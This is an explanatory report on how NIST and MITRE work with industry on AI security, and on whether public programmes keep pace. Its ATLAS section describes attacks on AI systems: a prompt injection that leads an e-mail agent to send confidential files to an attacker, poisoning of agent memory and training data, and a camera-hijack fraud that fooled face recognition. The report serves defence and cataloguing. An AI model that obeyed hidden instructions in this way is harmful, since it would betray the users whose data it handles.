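# Why NIST and MITRE work with industry on AI security, and whether government programmes can keep pace

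## NIST, MITRE and what is meant by a pace problem

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), founded in 1901, is the national measurement laboratory of the United States. It is part of the Department of Commerce and works on subjects as varied as atomic clocks, fire safety and cybersecurity. The MITRE Corporation is a private nonprofit organisation that runs research centres for federal agencies. Both do much of their work on the security of artificial intelligence (AI) jointly with the companies that build, sell or use it, but neither can order those companies to do anything.

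Joint work takes time because companies have to agree to take part, committees have to settle a text, and somebody has to pay. Meanwhile, AI developers release new models every few months. Whether public programmes can keep up depends partly on their speed and partly on their powers, and the powers come first because they set the terms for everything else.

### NIST and voluntary standards

*Super intelligence* (2017), NIST's topic page on AI, describes the agency's work as research, testing, writing guidelines and standards, and spreading good practice. NIST does not license, inspect or fine AI developers. A company can legally ignore NIST's advice on securing a model unless a statute, regulation or contract makes it binding.

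Federal law allows the Secretary of Commerce to make certain NIST information-security standards compulsory for federal agencies' own systems, and agencies write NIST documents into their contracts with suppliers. In both cases the obligation comes from the statute or the contract, and NIST only supplies the text. A voluntary standard is a specification or practice of this kind, which people have agreed on and which nobody has to follow until a law or contract requires it.

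US law strongly favours such standards. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, signed in March 1996, requires all federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus standards bodies. These are mostly private organisations in which manufacturers, users and other interested parties work out specifications together. Agencies must also consult those bodies, and must take part in their work where that serves the public interest and fits the agency's mission and budget. An agency may use other standards if a consensus standard would conflict with the law or be impractical, but its head must then send the reasons to the Office of Management and Budget, which reports them to Congress every year. The Act's definition of a technical standard includes management practices as well as product specifications. This matters for AI because much of the security advice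 concerns how to run a process.

NIST's job under the Act is to coordinate federal, state and local standards work with that of the private sector and to remove needless duplication. It also collects the agencies' explanations. For fiscal year 2024, NIST compiled reports from 23 agencies and listed the policy's aims as lowering costs and regulatory burdens, encouraging US enterprises to grow, and gaining the benefits of setting standards with industry, but did not include speed.

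This part of the Act imposes duties only on agencies, not on companies. An agency that follows the default gets a standard that industry has already accepted, but it depends on the timetable of a committee it does not control.

### The centre for advanced AI, and the change from "AI" to "SI"

NIST deals with the developers of advanced AI mainly through one office, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The office's home page describes it as "industry's primary point of contact" in the US government for testing and joint research on commercial systems. CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers and runs unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that might threaten national security, focusing on demonstrable risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It compares American systems with those of adversaries, looks for backdoors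 in the adversaries' systems, and helps industry write voluntary standards. Its job also includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which is trade advocacy and a slightly odd task for a neutral laboratory.

The Biden administration announced the office in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's Commerce Secretary, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It took its present name, CAISSI, in autumn 2026. This last change altered very little else. NIST now describes the centre's purpose in the same sentence it used to introduce CAISI (NIST, 2025), with "AI" changed to "SI".

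Control of the office may have changed more than its duties. The administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by the news site The Information on 12 October. The officials would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to co-manage the centre six months earlier. The move would put part of the testing centre's leadership directly under people who make policy.

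"SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term the federal executive has used since 29 September 2026, when Trump signed the order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*. AI developers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human ability. The order defines the term far more broadly, using the definition of AI already in federal statute. That definition covers any machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect a real or virtual environment, so it arguably includes spam filters.

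*AI by any other name?* (Dickey, 2026), a lawyer's analysis of the order, explains that agencies must write "SI" in correspondence, websites, reports, policy papers and other non-statutory documents. Statutes still say "AI", and nobody has to rewrite existing regulations or contracts. The president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of super intelligence. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found both terms side by side on the websites of several departments. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep "artificial intelligence". Readers can take "SI" in the title of a NIST document to mean AI.

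### MITRE and its research centres

MITRE's standing in Washington comes from the federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) it runs, not from public office or regulatory powers. *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, a section of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rulebook, sets the ground rules for these centres. An FFRDC exists to meet a special long-term research need that neither an agency's own staff nor ordinary contractors could meet as effectively. A university, a nonprofit or an industrial firm can operate one.

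An FFRDC gets access to more government and supplier data than a normal contractor would see, including sensitive and proprietary data, and to government staff and facilities. In return, it must work in the public interest, objectively and independently, stay free of organisational conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsoring agency. The government does not intend it to use its privileged access to compete with private firms. It may work for others when the law allows and the private sector does not offer the same work. The regulation also encourages long relationships between agency and centre, partly to maintain "a quick response capability". Staff who already know an agency's systems can respond without first spending a year learning them.

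In 2014, NIST chose MITRE to run a federally funded research and development centre for cybersecurity. NIST is also putting $20 million into two newer AI centres that MITRE manages. MITRE runs the list that gives each known software flaw an identifier, and NIST adds further data about the flaws. MITRE also keeps a separate public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, called ATLAS.

MITRE can give competing companies a neutral place to work together. *Partnerships That Power the Mission* (2026) attributes this to MITRE's public-interest mission and freedom from commercial conflicts. For example, carmakers voluntarily send proprietary vehicle data to MITRE, which combines them with crash data to find out when driver-assistance systems work. A carmaker might well hesitate to share the same data with a rival or a regulator. The publication is MITRE's own, so its account of these strengths is not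 independent. It also describes a partnership with Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, whose supercomputer powers the "sandbox" in which MITRE tries out commercial AI products for government. The FFRDC rules forbid conflicts of interest but do not require distance from industry, and MITRE works closely with companies as part of its job.

### The agreements that join them to companies

NIST's most important instrument for working with industry is the cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA. Under the 1995 Act, a federal laboratory may accept money, staff, services and property from a company, and may provide all of these except money in return. It can use the company's money to hire people beyond the agency's normal staffing limits, which is one of the few ways a public laboratory can grow faster than its budget. This can also make the laboratory financially dependent on firms whose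 products it studies.

Rights to inventions give the company much of its incentive. A company keeps the title to whatever its own employees invent alone, and normally grants the government a free licence. For inventions that laboratory staff helped make, the company can choose an exclusive licence within a field of use agreed beforehand. The government again keeps a free licence for its own purposes, but may not publish the company's trade secrets when it uses that licence. It can make the company license the invention to others only in exceptional circumstances, such as a health or safety need that the company has failed to meet. NIST's AI centre also has a CRADA with a nonprofit, OpenMined.

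A consortium applies the same idea to many parties at once. Each member signs an agreement with NIST and contributes expertise, staff or equipment to a shared problem. An FFRDC task lets a sponsoring agency assign work to a centre such as MITRE's under a standing agreement, without a new competition each time. A grant gives public money to a university, nonprofit or company for a project that serves a public purpose, and leaves the recipient fairly free in how to carry it out. CAISI's voluntary testing agreements are mainly meant to secure access to a developer's models. Agencies also make agreements with each other. For example, CAISI signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, to support the evaluation of AI when the government buys it.

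All of these programmes are voluntary for companies, so what the government gets from them depends on what companies think they will gain by taking part.

### Three meanings of "AI security"

People use "AI security" to mean three different jobs. The first is protecting AI systems from attack. An attacker might hide instructions in a web page that an AI agent (a model that takes actions on a user's behalf) will later read, or slip false examples into a model's training data. The second is defending against attackers who use AI, for example to find flaws in software or to get help with a chemical weapon. The victims of these attacks may not own any AI systems. The third is using AI for defence, as when an electricity company uses a model to search its network for weaknesses before an attacker finds them.

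NIST and MITRE work on all three. NIST lists guidelines for the security of AI systems and evaluations of dangerous capabilities among CAISI's duties. One of the centres that NIST funds at MITRE is meant to promote the use of AI to protect critical infrastructure, which is AI for defence. Some cases fit more than one of these categories. For example, if a foreign model contains a hidden backdoor, its buyer has to protect an AI system from the people who made it.

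These meanings are easy to confuse, and confusing them causes mistakes. A good catalogue of attacks on models does not help a hospital after a criminal has used AI to break into its ageing software. Success in one job also does not imply progress in the next, because the same skill lets a model find flaws for defenders and attackers alike.

### The pace problem

A pace problem occurs when a technology changes faster than the public programmes meant to guide, test or buy it. The idea is much older than present-day AI.

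David Collingridge, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), described the pace problem as a dilemma. Early in the life of a technology, society can change its course cheaply but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, the technology is so much a part of the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission early in the twentieth century, which thought the worst thing about cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Nobody then could have foreseen the suburbs and smog that cars would bring. Collingridge concluded that, since foresight will often fail, decision-makers should prefer choices they can correct later at low cost.

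Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert gave the problem its usual name in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight: The Pacing Problem* (2011), a volume of essays they edited. Marchant, a law professor, argued that the problem has two parts. The first is that legal frameworks tend to assume a static world, so a rule describes the technology of the year it was written. The second is that the legislatures, agencies and courts that could update the rules have themselves been slowing down.

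The two diagnoses call for different remedies. If slow institutions are the problem, faster ones would narrow the gap. Speed helps less with Collingridge's dilemma, because an agency that acts sooner knows less and may entrench a standard for the wrong problem, the equivalent of road dust. The ability to revise standards helps with this. Voluntary standards have an advantage here, since an agency can withdraw a guideline more easily than Congress can amend a statute, but companies are free to ignore the revisions.

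How fast a public body moves also depends on who has to agree. NIST last edited its AI topic page, now titled "Super intelligence", on 30 September 2026, one day after the president's order. The statutory definition that the order borrows has not changed, because only Congress can amend it. Most AI security work needs more agreement than editing a web page but less than changing a statute. For example, NIST's draft on how to evaluate the extra help that AI gives people attempting a task was open for public comment in December 2026, with a deadline of 22 February 2027.

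### A simple measure

Simple arithmetic gives the size of the gap. If a quantity that matters in AI doubles every *d* months and an agency revises a document every *T* months, the quantity doubles *T/d* times between revisions, so it grows by a factor of 2^(*T/d*).

The quantity could be the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. As an illustration, if it doubled every nine months, it would grow by a factor of 2^(24/9), or about 6, over a document's two-year cycle, and by 2^(36/9), or 16, over a three-year cycle. If it rose sixfold a year instead, the factors would be 36 and 216.

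| Months between revisions | Growth if the quantity doubles every nine months | Growth if the quantity rises sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.6 times | 2.4 times |
| 12 | 2.5 times | 6 times |
| 24 | 6.3 times | 36 times |
| 36 | 16 times | 216 times |

Because the growth is exponential, halving the interval reduces the factor to its square root. Going from 36 months to 18 lowers it from 16 to 4, while going from 12 months to 6 lowers it much less. Drafting time also increases the factor. If evidence gathering stops *L* months before publication, the evidence is *T* + *L* months old when the next edition appears. With a two-year cycle, a year of drafting and review makes the evidence three years old by then, which raises the factor from 6 to 16.

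Computing power is only a rough proxy for how fast guidance goes stale, and sixteen times the computing power does not mean sixteen times the danger or sixteen times as many errors in the guidance. Chip sales can overstate the pace because they cover the whole market. Some new chips go into larger models, but others let more people use existing models, which may not require any change to a security guideline. Chip sales can also understate the pace, because better algorithms make a model more capable on the same chips.

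The kind of document matters at least as much as the rate. Advice to keep a record of who can copy a model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine what the model can do, applies to models of any size and could stand for a decade. A test result for one model goes out of date when the company releases a newer one. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and GLM-5.3 on 14 August, so when NIST's centre assessed GLM-5.2, its findings could describe the company's newest model for two months at most. Some guidance fails all at once, when developers start to use models in a new way. A guideline for chatbots that only answer questions can go out of date in a single quarter, even with no chips sold, if companies start to let the chatbots send e-mail and run code.

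## The case for working with industry, and the NIST–MITRE AI centres

The most obvious reason for NIST and MITRE to work with industry is that companies' own engineers and security teams are the first to know when their companies start using AI models in a new way. Officials usually learn of it later, and often only because a company tells them. Supporters of partnership also argue that companies employ most of the specialists, that people are more likely to adopt guidance they helped write, and that a neutral host can persuade competitors to share information they would never give each other directly. Some of these arguments have better evidence than others.

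### Four arguments for partnership

A company that offers its model as an online service can see how customers, including criminals, use it, which outsiders cannot do. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, describe a year of work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, on how attackers use AI in cyber operations. They classified the attacks using ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of cyberattackers' tactics and techniques, and shared some of the results with the telecommunications company Verizon for its 2026 report on data breaches. NIST could not have done this study alone, because it does not have Anthropic's records.

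But Anthropic decided what to count and what to publish, and a competitor with more embarrassing figures could have published nothing. The government needs the companies' data, but that does not mean sharing it should be optional. AI developers also lack some of the relevant data. After an attack on a water treatment plant, for example, much of the evidence is on the plant's own equipment, which only the operator can access.

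Companies also employ a large share of the people who understand these systems. The author list of one NIST guide gives a rough idea of that share. *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (Borchert, Howell and colleagues, 2025) explains how to secure a modern office network. It has 96 named authors, of whom five worked for NIST, ten for MITRE and two for consultancies. The other 79 (82%) worked for the 24 technology companies that took part.

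This sample is not quite fair, because the project consisted largely of installing those companies' products and so was bound to need people who knew them. MITRE also has expertise beyond its ten authors. Its *Rising to the Cyber Occasion* (2025) reports that more than 1,000 of its people work on cybersecurity. But general cybersecurity skill is much easier to find outside the big AI developers than knowledge of how a particular advanced model works, because developers keep many of their designs secret. Expertise is therefore a stronger reason to work with industry on protecting AI models from attack than on defending, say, a hospital's network.

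The claim about adoption is plausible but hard to test. Forescout, a security company that took part in the same project, praises the guide in *From Visibility to Control*, a post on its blog, so co-authorship does at least lead companies to promote a guide. But Forescout sells security products, while the organisations that have to adopt the guidance mostly buy them, and none of the authors worked for a bank or hospital. NIST also acknowledged when it released the guide that some organisations have no choice, because other rules already require them to secure their networks in this way. Isolating the effect of co-authorship would require comparing companies that helped to write a guide with similar ones that did not.

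Working examples of a neutral host include MITRE's pooling of carmakers' data and Illicit Virtual Asset Notification, a warning service for criminal uses of cryptocurrency. MITRE's *Activating the National Vision for Science* (2026) describes how vetted organisations in several countries use the service to alert one another to suspicious activity while each keeps ownership of its data. A currency exchange gains from its rivals' warnings but would not want to open its records to them, so a go-between without a commercial stake is useful to everyone.

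The case for a neutral host is good, but the host does not have to be MITRE, which goes too far in calling itself "uniquely positioned" for the role. In September 2026 the Center for Internet Security (2026), another nonprofit, announced a pilot with OpenAI to help state and local governments and infrastructure organisations use AI for defence. Industry can also organise itself. Geller (2026), in *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection*, reported on the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, whose biggest goal is to change how the country plans for a major cybersecurity crisis.

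Keeping companies' secrets also conflicts somewhat with publishing results, because companies will tell a host more if fewer people will see it, but guidance has to be public to be useful. NIST's main laboratory for joint security projects chose to publish openly, and it has existed long enough to show how such partnerships work in practice.

### The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence

NIST founded the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) in 2012 with the State of Maryland and Montgomery County, where it has its laboratories. The research centre that MITRE runs for NIST supplies some of the staff, but a NIST investigator leads each project, according to NCCoE's *About the Center*.

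NCCoE's *How We Work* sets out the procedure. Staff first discuss a problem with people in the affected industries, then publish a draft project description and revise it after public comment. NIST then advertises in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, for companies with suitable products. Accepted companies sign a cooperative research agreement to provide a product and people who know how to run it. Together they build a working example in the laboratory, and NIST publishes instructions for copying it. The NCCoE's project portfolio (2026) explains that a company that wants a longer relationship can sign a memorandum and become a standing partner, which lets it suggest new projects.

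The project that produced the 96-author guide was about "zero trust". Older network defences put a firewall around the office and treat everything inside it as trusted. This works badly once staff log in from home and the company's software runs in someone else's data centre. In a zero trust network, a user or device is not trusted just because it is inside the building or passed an earlier check. The policy engine decides whether to allow each request for access. A policy administrator then opens or closes the connection, and an enforcement point monitors it and can cut it off.

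In October 2020, NIST invited companies to join through *National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) Zero Trust Cybersecurity*. It chose them first come, first served within each product category, and gave its standing partners no priority. Each company had to supply its own experts and train NIST staff to operate its product. NIST contributed the laboratory, computers and support staff. In return, companies would learn whether their products worked with those of the other participants, which matters a good deal to a firm whose customers buy from several suppliers.

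The 24 companies and the NCCoE team spent four years installing, configuring and repairing 19 example networks. They tested these in simulated offices with several cloud services, a branch office and a coffee shop with public Wi-Fi. During that time, Broadcom bought VMware, whose products were already in the laboratory, and then sold the division that made them, which became a new company, Omnissa.

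NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2025) announced the final guide on 10 June 2025, four years and nearly eight months after the invitation. In that time, a quantity that doubles every nine months would grow roughly seventyfold. The project began two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by the time it ended, companies were already selling AI agents.

The delay did limited damage for zero trust. NIST had published the underlying principles in 2020, and checking every request is still sound advice. The NCCoE also released a draft with all 19 examples for public comment, so readers did not have to wait for the final version. But guidance on configuring a particular AI agent would be useless after four years, and probably after one. Working with industry gave NIST the products and people it needed, but the work was still slow.

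### The two AI Economic Security Centers

On 22 December 2025 NIST announced a newer and supposedly faster kind of partnership. It awarded $20 million to set up two centres run by MITRE, each called an "AI Economic Security Center". One is for manufacturing productivity, and the other is for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. Both are meant to develop AI agents and get American companies to use them, so their main product is technology rather than the instructions that the NCCoE produces.

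The manufacturing centre is supposed to help factories make valuable goods more cheaply and flexibly. Most of its announced work is industrial policy and has little to do with AI security. The infrastructure centre is more relevant to AI security. MITRE (2025) lists its tasks as detecting threats in real time, automating responses, predicting failures and searching large amounts of data for new risks. Nearly all of these tasks use AI for defence. NIST also mentioned adversaries' use of AI and the risks of relying on insecure AI, but in much less detail.

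NIST did not say how the two centres would divide the $20 million, and Manufacturing Dive noted that their locations were still undisclosed. NIST said it would rely on "existing resources", which suggests that Congress had not voted new money for the centres. By comparison, it planned to spend up to $70 million over five years on a separate institute for AI in manufacturing, with at least the same amount coming from nonfederal sources.

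MITRE contributed its existing ATLAS catalogue, its Nvidia-powered Federal AI Sandbox and CALDERA, a tool that automatically imitates an attacker so that defenders can test their defences. A sandbox is particularly useful for infrastructure because engineers can let an experimental agent make mistakes there, which they cannot do at a working power station.

Brian Abe, managing director of MITRE's national cybersecurity division, said in CyberScoop's *NIST, MITRE announce $20 million research effort on AI cybersecurity* that the goal for the centres was to make an exponential impact on American manufacturing and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure within three years. He did not name a quantity that should grow exponentially, and without one, nobody could tell in December 2028 whether MITRE had met the goal.

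The plan became more definite in August 2026, when NIST signed an agreement with the Department of Energy's Office of Science to join the Genesis Mission, a federal programme begun in late 2025 that aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The agreement made both centres' work part of the programme, as "two-year sprints".

The manufacturing centre's sprint concerns drones for civilian and military use. NIST wants to use AI and human-supervised robots to raise production capabilities tenfold in two years, which means doubling them about every seven months. Whether this is ambitious depends on the starting point, which NIST did not give. One small factory might well go from 100 drones a month to 1,000, but a tenfold rise in national output would need far more money than the centres have. According to TechRadar's *America pours $820 million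 into homegrown drone parts*, the Pentagon is backing an $820 million expansion at a single maker of drone components. The centres' joint budget is about one-fortieth of that. The centre can probably develop and test a method that manufacturers then pay to copy, and NIST says it wants strategies that other industries can reuse.

In the other sprint, the infrastructure centre will develop agents that detect cyberattacks on power grids, telecommunications, water treatment, finance and healthcare, and repair the damage, at "ultra-high-speed". This target has no number. A usable target might compare the median time from break-in to repair at a few named utilities before and after they install the agents. It would also have to include how often the agents acted when there was no attack.

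Neither NIST nor MITRE appears to have published a result from either centre by early December 2026. In August, eight months after the launch, MITRE was still describing what the centres would do. That is reasonable for projects with two or three years to run, but the centres don't yet provide evidence that this sort of partnership is faster than the NCCoE's.

### The operators' complaint

Nearly everyone CyberScoop asked about the centres liked the idea of government and industry working together. Gary Barlet, public sector chief technology officer at the cybersecurity company Illumio, complained that technologists too often build such centres for other technologists and leave out the people who run power grids and water systems. He said those operators, not the AI developers, will have to answer to Congress if something goes wrong. He wanted the centre to deal with power and water first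 and to give both sectors a real say in the work.

The NCCoE's record partly supports him. None of the 24 companies in the zero trust project runs a power grid or a waterworks, partly because the entry rules required a commercially available product, which a water utility doesn't have. Utilities can comment on drafts, and the NCCoE accepts expertise as a contribution to its projects. But a small utility that lends an engineer for four years doesn't get the better products and some publicity that a security company would get in return.

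Operators also know things that security companies may not, such as when it is safe to restart a treatment plant's computers to install a security update. A restart takes a few minutes in an office, but at the plant it may stop the water. Much of operators' equipment is "operational technology", meaning computers that control physical processes such as pumps and turbines. Mark Peters, MITRE's chief executive, has said that this area gets too little attention. MITRE (2026) quotes him as saying that its designers built it for reliability rather than security, and that connecting it to modern networks creates new risks.

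Project Watershed 250, a six-month federal pilot in Texas, is one way to involve operators. It connects the state's water utilities with 13 companies, including Microsoft, Google and the industrial security firm Dragos, according to Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026). The companies look for weaknesses and help fix them. The pilot started while at least 12 states were dealing with suspected Iranian cyberattacks. WaterWorld's *Trump administration launches Texas water cybersecurity pilot* reported that the National Association of Water Companies praised the White House and its partners for it. The utilities take part from the beginning, but mainly as recipients of help, so they have less say than Barlet asked for.

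### Reliability before speed

Two other specialists told Cybersecurity Dive, when NIST announced the centres, that the infrastructure centre should start with reliability. Andrew Lohn is a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former director for emerging technology policy at the White House's National Security Council. Nick Reese is chief operating officer of Optica Labs, which stress-tests AI, and held a similar post at the Department of Homeland Security. Reese's company stands to gain from more testing, but Lohn has no such obvious interest and reached much the same conclusion.

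Lohn argued that existing safety standards assume machines almost never fail and people often do, so engineers surround people with protections such as cockpit alarms and speed bumps. AI systems are machines that do fail, and not always in the ways people do, so these protections may miss their mistakes. Lohn wanted research into standards for this new kind of component, rather than to keep AI out of infrastructure. He expected that without that research, AI systems would do well in demonstrations but seldom reach real use.

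Reese objected that most tests measure how well a model performs, and few measure whether the people who rely on it make accurate decisions. He thought other researchers were already working to protect models and datasets from hackers, and that NIST and MITRE could do more good by testing systems at the point where people use them.

This matters for a centre that wants very fast repairs. Suppose an agent examines a million events a day on a utility's network, of which ten belong to real attacks. If it catches all ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless events, it raises about 1,000 false alarms a day, and only about 1% of its alarms are real. A person reviewing the alarms would waste time on the false ones, but an agent that acts by itself within a second would interfere with legitimate operations about 1,000 times a day, possibly by disconnecting a pump. Making the agent faster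 would not increase the share of alarms that are real, and it would remove the time in which somebody could notice a mistake.

The opposing case is that attackers also use AI, so a defence that waits for a person may be too late. An agent could address both concerns by automatically taking steps that are easy to undo, such as suspending one user's account, and leaving anything that affects physical equipment to an operator. Somebody has to determine which steps are easy to undo at a given plant, which is another reason to involve the people who run it. Models have improved much since Lohn and Reese spoke, but companies have also adopted them more widely. *Load-Bearing*, a paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, warned on 3 December 2026 that the adoption of AI in American critical infrastructure was outrunning the ability to guard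 against its risks.

### Conflicts of interest

Companies that help write guidance may steer it towards what they sell, even without doing anything dishonest. If every example in a guide uses commercial products, readers will tend to conclude that security is something they buy. Nobody sells cheap measures such as deleting old accounts, so no company has a commercial reason to send an engineer to argue for them.

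The zero trust project is open to this criticism. Vendors employed four-fifths of the guide's authors, every product a company offered had to be commercially available, and at least one participant now uses the guide in its marketing. The Genesis Mission gives companies a more direct financial motive. They have committed $2.5 billion to it in computing power, access to models and other help, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026) reports that companies contribute in the hope of future revenue. That is a normal motive for a business, but it is also a reason to check the resulting advice.

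NIST's first answer is public comment, which the NCCoE invites on both the project description and the draft guide. Anyone can request the comments on the zero trust guide under the Freedom of Information Act. Public comment works well against errors and blatant favouritism, but less well when most of the people with the time and knowledge to comment work for other vendors.

Open publication is probably a better safeguard. NCCoE guides come with lists of materials and configuration files, so an independent engineer can rebuild an example and see whether it works. The number of competitors helps too, because 24 companies are unlikely to agree on a text that favours one of them. But they might all be happy with a text that favours buying security products in general.

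The NCCoE's model agreement with companies also rules out endorsing or evaluating commercial products. This protects NIST from accusations of favouritism, but it means that a utility can learn from the guide how to connect 19 combinations of products but not which combination is best.

The remaining defence is the conflict-of-interest rules for federally funded research centres, which apply to MITRE but not to the participating companies. It is also unclear how far these rules cover the two AI centres. NIST called the $20 million an "award" and said the partnership would draw on MITRE's experience of running federally funded research centres, but did not specify whether the new centres fall under the same rules.

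NIST also did not describe any procedure for public comment when it announced the centres in December or the sprints in August. A two-year project may not have time for the NCCoE's full process, but it could still publish its test results for every agent, including those that failed, and name the companies that supplied them. Operators could then judge the products themselves, and companies would find it harder to use their place in the partnership to win sales.

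## MITRE ATLAS: how companies and MITRE catalogue attacks on AI

Since 2020, MITRE has worked with industry in a quicker way through ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), a free public catalogue of the ways people attack AI systems. Companies supply much of its content. It mostly concerns protecting AI systems from attack rather than using AI for defence. MITRE can add an entry without first installing 24 companies' products in a laboratory, so ATLAS gives some idea of how fast joint work can go when it describes a problem rather than producing a tested solution.

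### Tactics, techniques, mitigations and case studies

MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as a knowledge base of attackers' behaviour, based on real-world observations, that gives defenders a common language. Two security teams that both write "the attacker got in through the chatbot" may mean different things, but if both cite the same numbered technique, they can compare their findings.

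The two catalogues have the same basic parts. A tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as getting into a system or stealing data from it. A technique is a way to achieve that goal, and a sub-technique is a more specific version of a technique. A mitigation is a measure that can stop a technique from working. A case study describes one attack as a series of techniques. MITRE displays the tactics as the columns of a table and lists the techniques under each one, which is why people call the table a matrix.

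Suppose an AI agent reads and answers a company's e-mail. An attacker sends it a message with hidden instructions, a technique called prompt injection. The agent follows the instructions and uses its e-mail tool to send the attacker confidential files. ATLAS lists this second step as a separate technique, "exfiltration via AI agent tool invocation". One of its mitigations is to log how people and programs use a model, which would at least help the company find out what happened.

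MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the catalogue's data file for July 2026, defines 16 tactics, of which 14 link to a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two are specific to AI. "AI model access" means gaining some way to use or inspect the model, and "AI attack staging" means preparing an attack on that model, for example by poisoning it or by training a stand-in to practise on. Most stages of an attack on an AI system are therefore familiar to security teams. The security company Vectra AI estimates in *MITRE ATLAS explained* that about 70% of the mitigations also correspond to existing security controls.

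Attacks that use AI against ordinary systems belong mainly in ATT&CK. Its latest version, dated 13 October 2026 in MITRE's *Updates* (2026), added attacks on American water utilities, an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems, and several techniques that involve AI. MITRE also updates ATLAS whenever it releases a new version of ATT&CK. That helps with mixed cases, such as an intruder who uses AI to break into a network and then tampers with the victim's AI model.

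### From the 2020 threat matrix to the current catalogue

MITRE built the first version of ATLAS with Microsoft and a group of other companies and academics, according to *MITRE ATLAS*, by the training site CyberDefenders. Created in October 2020, it was called the Adversarial ML (machine learning) Threat Matrix. MITRE relaunched it as ATLAS in June 2021, with a website and 13 case studies.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
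|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 42 |
| May 2026 | 16 | 101 | not counted here | not counted here |

The 2021 figures come from MITRE's release note *June 2021* (2021), and the September 2025 figures come from its *Updates* (2025). The November totals come from Vectra AI, and the last row comes from a copy of MITRE's data for May 2026. The training company EC-Council counted 57 case studies in August 2026.

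The number of tactics has hardly changed in five years, while the number of techniques has more than tripled. Attackers still want to get in, stay in and steal things, but AI developers keep building systems that can be attacked in new ways. Because ATLAS is organised by attackers' goals, MITRE can add many new attacks without redesigning it, which helps when the technology changes quickly.

MITRE added 20 case studies between June 2021 and September 2025, and another 24 in the following 11 months, more than five times the earlier rate. Some of that increase must come from more attacks and some from more people looking for them, but the totals don't separate the two.

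Many of the newer entries concern agents. In September 2025 MITRE worked with Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, to add techniques such as planting false information in an agent's memory. In the same update, MITRE also renamed the entry "LLM plugin compromise" to "AI agent tool invocation", because plugins were add-ons for the chatbots of a few years earlier and the old name no longer suited the systems under attack.

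### A worked example: the Shanghai tax fraud

One of the oldest case studies describes a fraud against a Chinese government tax platform that used face recognition to check who was logging in. Prosecutors in Shanghai said the fraudsters bought other people's personal details and photographs on the black market. The South China Morning Post reported in *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* that the fraudsters turned the photographs into videos of faces blinking and nodding, and fed the platform these videos in place of a live picture. Their shell company could then issue fake tax invoices to its clients.

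ATLAS breaks the fraud into eight steps, according to a third-party copy of the entry, *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*. The first, collecting the photographs and personal details, is classed as reconnaissance. The next four are resource development: opening accounts in the victims' names, and obtaining phones, software to replace the camera picture and software to animate the photographs. Showing the video to the face-recognition service is AI model access, getting past the service is initial access, and issuing the invoices is impact.

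The tax authorities could not see half of these steps. They could have noticed the new accounts, the login or the invoices, but not somebody buying a phone. The breakdown also suggests that the platform needed a second proof of identity, or a way to check that the video came from a working camera. Training the model to tell faces apart more accurately would have done little, because the video showed the right face.

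The entry's weak point is the amount of money involved. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID, 2023) repeats ATLAS's wording that two people managed to "fraudulently collect $77 million", and that figure is often quoted as the loss. But it is really the value of the fake invoices, which the South China Morning Post gives as 500 million yuan, then about $76 million. A fraudster who sells a false invoice does not normally receive its full value, and the state does not lose that amount in tax either.

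### How an incident becomes an entry

The process starts when somebody reports an attack. Anyone can propose a case study or technique through the ATLAS website. In September 2024, MITRE set up AI Incident Sharing for incidents that companies would rather not publicise. Trusted contributors send in reports and receive anonymised data about other members' incidents (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI*, 2024). MITRE already ran a similar scheme for aviation safety.

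A report covers the AI components involved, the affected system and its users, the attacker, and how the attack was detected. MITRE uses STIX, a standard format for exchanging threat information, so that security software can read the reports. MITRE then removes identifying details and keeps the technical ones. Deleting a company's name may not be enough, because a detailed description of an unusual system can reveal who owns it.

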